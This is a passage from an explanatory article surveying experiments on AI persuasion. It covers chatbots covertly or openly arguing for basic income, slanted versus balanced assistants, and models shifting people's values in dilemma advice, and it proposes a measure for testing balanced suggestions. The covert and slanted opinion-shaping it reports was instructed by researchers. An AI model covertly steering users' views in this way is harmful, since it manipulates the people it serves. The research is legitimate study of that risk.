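Covert argument failed partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

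The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but by the time they measured the effect of the covert arguments, many of those were days or weeks old.

Writers are less protected by the scarcity of openings for a model to sway their opinions. Someone writing an essay on basic income has already raised the subject, and the model can influence every paragraph. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that situation. Before the eight weeks began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to be either favourable or balanced. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

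That is close to the effect of about 0.2 in the 2023 autocomplete experiment, which was also about social media, although its comparison group had no assistant. A slanted model may therefore have a modest effect on the people who use it to write about the topic but little effect on the public as a whole. The three-week result also suggests that such a shift does not always disappear quickly, at least after a conversation.

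### Suggestions that favour balance

The slanted assistants all favoured one side, whereas ordinary models often give two-sided answers. No published experiment seems to have tested whether balanced writing suggestions make writers more neutral. The side experiment by Velez and colleagues included a balanced chatbot, but only as a baseline for the favourable one, so it doesn't show how the balanced chatbot affected opinions.

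The closest evidence comes from conversations about personal dilemmas. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text of considerations written by the same models. In the conversations, the models had instructions to help people think without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The people who had conversations then gave personal interests, such as achievement, more weight relative to social ones than those who read the text did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had almost disappeared by the next task.

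A model can therefore affect people's priorities without taking a side. But Rahman and colleagues measured general values, and their participants wrote the advice without the model's help, so the results don't show that balanced suggestions would change a writer's opinion on the death penalty.

A balanced model might also make people less confident in their views without changing which side they take. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with a model made people less sure of their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but finds no sign that a model could make them more sure. But those models had instructions to strengthen or weaken a view, not to be balanced. Losing confidence also isn't always harmful, because someone who has just learned of a good objection should be less sure.

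An experiment on balanced suggestions would need a different measure from the one in these studies. If death penalty supporters' ratings fall from 5 to 4.5 on the five-point scale and an equal number of opponents' ratings rise from 1 to 1.5, everyone has moved towards the middle, but the average is still 3. Researchers would have to measure how far each person moved towards the midpoint and compare that with people who wrote alone, because people who give extreme answers often give milder ones when asked again. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues already recorded participants' earlier opinions and included such a control group, so the main change would be to the assistant's hidden instruction.
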